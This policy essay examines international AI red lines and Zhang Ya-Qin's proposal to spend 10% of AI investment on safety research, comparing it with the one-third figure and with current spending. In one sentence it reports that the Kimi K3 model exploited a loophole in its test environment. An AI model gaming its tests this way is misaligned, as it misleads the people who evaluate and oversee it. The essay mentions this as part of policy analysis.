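Futurism wrote that the Venice text was strong on remedies but "relatively vague" about the risks and how they might arise. The terms "unduly" and "substantially" are also vague. Scientists can reply that a short statement is meant to settle principles and that regulators can add numbers later, as the Venice thresholds would allow. That reply works for "substantially", because researchers can measure how much AI improves people's performance, but it works less well for "unduly", which requires a judgement about legitimate power that no test can settle.

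Nobody has the authority to enforce the red lines. Global Network Initiative's *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* observes that international AI safety still rests largely on voluntary commitments and declarations. Making market access conditional on compliance would give governments a real sanction, but only if the largest markets joined. It would do little about military systems, which nobody needs to sell abroad, or about models that anyone can download for free.

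Rivalry makes such an agreement harder. Thorbecke writes that Beijing has dismissed some warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as attempts to hold China back. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "feel the risks" that worry American companies. Chinese models may already be close enough to American ones to pose similar risks. Thorbecke reports that Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its test environment.

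The Beijing signatories pointed out that rivals had cooperated to avoid nuclear war. In a more recent precedent that involved AI directly, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that AI should not be given control of nuclear weapons, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). That red line concerns what governments do with AI, so the two sides did not have to agree on how to measure a model's abilities. It was also easy to accept, since neither government wanted to hand over control. A limit on self-improvement would require both sides to give up much more if they thought self-improvement decided who led in AI.

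The hardest technical problem is proving that a model lacks an ability. A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. The Venice signatories accepted that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model and cannot guarantee safety. Their safety cases would combine tests with evidence about the model's design and the developer's organisation. Mathematical proof would be better, but nobody can yet produce it for a large general-purpose model. Regulators would therefore have to decide how much doubt to accept, which is partly a political choice. Dong Ting of Tsinghua similarly argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that better verification cannot remove politics from decisions about where to draw red lines.

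Testing also carries risks. To find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, developers may remove safeguards and encourage it to try, and in 2026 such tests led to real attacks. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist formerly at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI should probably have physically separated its test environment from the internet. It is reasonable to require better isolation for testing, but abandoning the tests would leave developers knowing even less about their models.

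### A wider meaning in China

Chinese leaders have continued to call for human control of AI. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", according to MIRI. His aim overlaps with those of the Beijing statement, although he did not adopt its five red lines.

Other Chinese advisers use "red line" more broadly. Ji reported in *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government 'red lines'* that Xue Lan suggested clear red lines for AI applications at the Boao Forum in March 2025. Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary-general of China's cabinet, called for careful scrutiny of AI that replaces workers without improving services or helping the environment. Her concern is legitimate, but it needs a different kind of rule. Governments can weigh lost jobs against higher productivity and change course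 if they get the balance wrong, while the Beijing red lines are for harms they may have no chance to correct.

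## Reserving a share of AI spending for safety research

Nobody can yet prove that a powerful model will stay within the red lines, and Zhang wants the organisations that fund AI to also fund research on its risks. According to Yicai, he said at the China Development Forum on 24 March 2024 that AI developers should put 10% of their funds into studying risk. The organisers' summary of his remarks includes a call for more spending on risk research but gives no percentage. In the June 2024 paper, the proposal is for at least 10% of investment in large models, and it also covers national foundations and research institutions.

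The rule would therefore apply to Zhang's own institute, Tsinghua AIR. In a text the institute published in 2024, he wrote that it had recently made significant progress in research on risk and governance, but he did not say how much it spent on that research.

He counts both technical and policy work as risk research. For technical work, the June paper lists considering risk from the start of a system's design, making models easier to explain, and making systems more transparent. Policy research means working out rules that meet ethical and legal standards, and helping countries cooperate so that differences between their rules do not cause further problems. In the AIR text, he urged engineers to start studying risk immediately so that researchers, companies and governments would advance together and not become opponents.

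### Ten percent or a third

Two weeks before the forum, Zhang had signed the Beijing statement, in which IDAIS called on AI developers and government funders to invest at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets in safety. In its Oxford statement, IDAIS (2023) had already asked leading developers to commit the same share and governments to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

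Zhang also co-authored a paper with Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) that used this figure. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* asked major technology companies and public funders to reserve at least a third of their AI spending for safety research. Insurance Journal (2023) reported the demand that October, a week before the first international AI safety summit. *Science* published the final version of the paper on 20 May 2024, and Zhang's own paper, with the lower figure, followed 17 days later.

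Zhang did not explain the difference in the June paper or the AIR text, and neither account of his forum speech includes an explanation. He probably had not given up on the one-third figure, since he endorsed it before and after the speech. Perhaps he thought executives were more likely to accept 10%.

The two figures are also percentages of different things. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on AI, including $6 billion on R&D. That total is realistic, since Epoch AI, a research group, cites projections for Anthropic in 2025 that imply costs of about $9.7 billion.

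| Rule | Calculation | Safety budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of all AI spending | 10% of $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 10% of R&D | 10% of $6 billion | $600 million |
| A third of R&D | One third of $6 billion | $2 billion |

Zhang's forum proposal, as Yicai reported it, fits the first row. The June paper's phrase "investment in large models" could mean either of the first two rows, or something much narrower. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for R&D in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs for its released models. If the invented company counted only its final runs, and these took a tenth of its R&D budget, its safety budget would be $60 million.

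The Beijing demand is therefore twice as large as Zhang's on the broadest reading of his proposal and more than 30 times as large on the narrowest. The two would be equal only for a company that spent 30% of its AI budget on R&D and applied Zhang's 10% to all of it. Without a defined base, companies could choose whichever reading cost them least.

### The case for a fixed share

A company that pays for safety research bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to the public and to other companies. A rival could spend the same money on a more capable model and take the company's customers. Bengio and colleagues warned that, without breakthroughs in safety, developers would have to risk either creating unsafe systems or falling behind competitors willing to take more risks. If every company has to spend the same share of its AI budget on safety, none loses ground. But this works only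 among the companies that the rule covers, so a rule that applied only in China or only in the United States would give the other country's developers an advantage.

A percentage also grows with the industry, unlike a fixed sum, but it is less fair to companies at the frontier. Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learns from the leaders may be able to reproduce their results for a fraction of the cost. Under Zhang's rule, that competitor would have to set aside much less for safety research, even if its model were just as dangerous.

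None of these documents shows how its figure was calculated. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) offers one way to estimate what safety is worth, using a model in which a benevolent planner chooses between risky advanced AI and safe AI that costs society part of its consumption every year. Even at the lowest risk that AI experts give, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption for safe AI, which is far more money than 10% of investment in AI. However, the planner is buying complete safety, and nobody knows how much safety a research budget can buy. The result therefore supports spending more than today, but it doesn't show whether the share should be 10% or a third.

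Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a laboratory that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Gan found that a regulator would lose little by setting a constant safety share before knowing how well safety research worked, unless safety research also made models more capable. This is encouraging for Zhang, who has to propose a number under the same uncertainty.

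Gan's other results give less support to a flat 10%. They suggest that the laboratory should do more safety research early, relative to the computing power it gives customers, because early knowledge reduces every later danger. In the baseline scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety in this way cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The 75% is an assumption, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast.

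Zhang did not address where the money would come from. Taking it from capability research would slow the arrival of more powerful models, which would give safety research time to catch up but also delay the models' benefits. Gan calculates that capability research would be the cheaper source for one frontier laboratory, whose accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers.

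### What is spent now

Outsiders have to guess how much companies spend on safety research. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) surveyed companies on how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five companies returned the survey, but only the Chinese developer Z.ai (Zhipu AI) gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their size. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made a rough estimate of staffing and concluded that investment in safety roles looked like a "rounding error" compared with the money going into more powerful systems.

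Publications are easier to count. Bengio and colleagues cited estimates that 1-3% of AI papers were about safety, but these are several years old and weak evidence about budgets. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares what individual companies publish. A participant in its discussion objected that frontier laboratories rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. If so, safety will take up a larger share of their papers than of their spending.

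The best figures on safety funding are for charitable giving. The 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave roughly $570 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals are somewhat too high, because Manifund counts some grants twice and the figures for the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, include work on other catastrophic risks. A tenth of what OpenAI spent on computing power for R&D in 2024 was $500 million, nearly as much as all these funders gave in 2025.

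The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could increase funding for AI safety. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the foundation had committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", and would invest at least the first $1 billion within a year of March 2026. Manifund expects about $250 million of the foundation's money to go to AI safety in 2026. By 1 November, the foundation had still not published a list of the AI resilience grants it was finalising in June.

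Figures for government spending are scarcer. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million, but companies and charities also contribute, so the total overstates what the government pays. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts worldwide spending on safety and alignment research at close to zero percent of economic output. That figure is a poor measure of whether spending meets Zhang's proposal, because even a tenth of all AI investment would be a small part of the world economy.

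These estimates use different bases, and none gives the percentage of a company's AI budget that goes to safety. But they suggest that most developers spend well under a third of that budget on safety, and probably under 10% if product safety is excluded.

Zhang Hongjiang, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and is now a partner at the venture capital firm Source Code Capital, shares Zhang Ya-Qin's view that safety funding is far too low. In September 2026, he warned that global investment in keeping AI under control was far from adequate, according to Yicai's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*. He wanted developers to put more resources into testing reliability and security than into extending what models can do.

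Zhang Hongjiang gave no target but pointed out that most research money for nuclear power plants now goes to safety. By that standard, even a third would be low. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear power is a mature technology, and its engineers have less reason to spend heavily on new capabilities. He also thought self-restraint by individual countries or institutions would not be enough, and called for cross-border supervision.

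### What would count as safety research

A promise to reserve resources for safety can fail, as OpenAI's did. In July 2023 the company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to work on controlling AI more intelligent than people. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that half a dozen people familiar with the team doing this work said it never received close to that amount, and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker, put the team's share at about 1-2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year.

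One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year. OpenAI later described the pledge as covering its AI safety work in general, which would let it count work by other teams. Zhang's proposal avoids one weakness of the pledge because it applies to continuing investment, not only to what a company owned on a certain date. But as with the pledge, companies could still dispute what counts toward the share.

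Z.ai's answer to the survey shows why the definition matters. The company described its safety team's work as "immediate product safety", including filters and measures to stop users from getting round a model's restrictions. This work prevents harm, but a company needs much of it just to sell a chatbot. If it counts towards the 10%, a developer could meet the target by reclassifying existing staff in its accounts. If it does not, developers may neglect practical protections in favour of research that qualifies.

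The longer list by Bengio and colleagues has the same difficulty. It includes research on honesty, on how models work inside, on tests for dangerous abilities and on defences against AI-enabled attacks, but also research to make models behave reliably in new situations. Customers will pay for reliability even if no rule requires it. A better understanding of how a model works inside may also help its developer build a stronger one.

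There may not be enough capable researchers to spend the money on. If every developer had to reach 10% within a year, they would bid up the salaries of the same specialists and might fill the remaining posts with people who had little to contribute. Zhang recognised part of this problem when he urged the most talented people to go into governance research. Increasing the share gradually would give universities time to train more specialists. Some research can also use more money without many more staff, because it needs large amounts of computing power. Kahn's sources said that a shortage of chips had held back OpenAI's team, which had about 25 members when it closed.

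Even well-defined spending may achieve little. A company could meet the 10% requirement without learning anything, and it would still have to spend the full amount if it found a cheap way to make its models safer. Bengio and colleagues admitted that technical work might not solve the problems in time. They suggested prizes and advance purchase commitments alongside ordinary grants, so that some of the money would depend on results.

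### Who would check

The spending would be easier to check if each company published its total AI spending, its R&D spending and what it spent on each kind of safety research. An auditor could then confirm the figures. Auditors can trace money and computing power, but they would find it harder to judge whether an experiment was really about safety.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes to get round this by requiring companies to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety research and to publish the results and most of the code. A company could still use that share for capability research, but it would be paying the full cost of work that benefits its competitors. The minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and might later rise to 25%. However, companies would keep their most advanced systems out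 of experiments they had to publish, so the research might not apply to the models that matter most. The AI Futures Project would let researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold sensitive details.

A company could also give the money to an outside fund, which would choose the projects. This would largely prevent relabelling, since the company could no longer count its own product work. The Alignment Project already works somewhat like this, with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others, but it has only £27 million, while the hypothetical company alone would contribute $1 billion at 10%. A fund of that size would need managers whose jobs did not depend on the companies.

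Outside researchers would also need access to the models. Two companies told the Future of Life Institute that they had given an outside tester at most two to three weeks of continuous access before a release. That may be enough to run a set of tests but is too short for most research, so developers would have to provide long-term access as well as funding.
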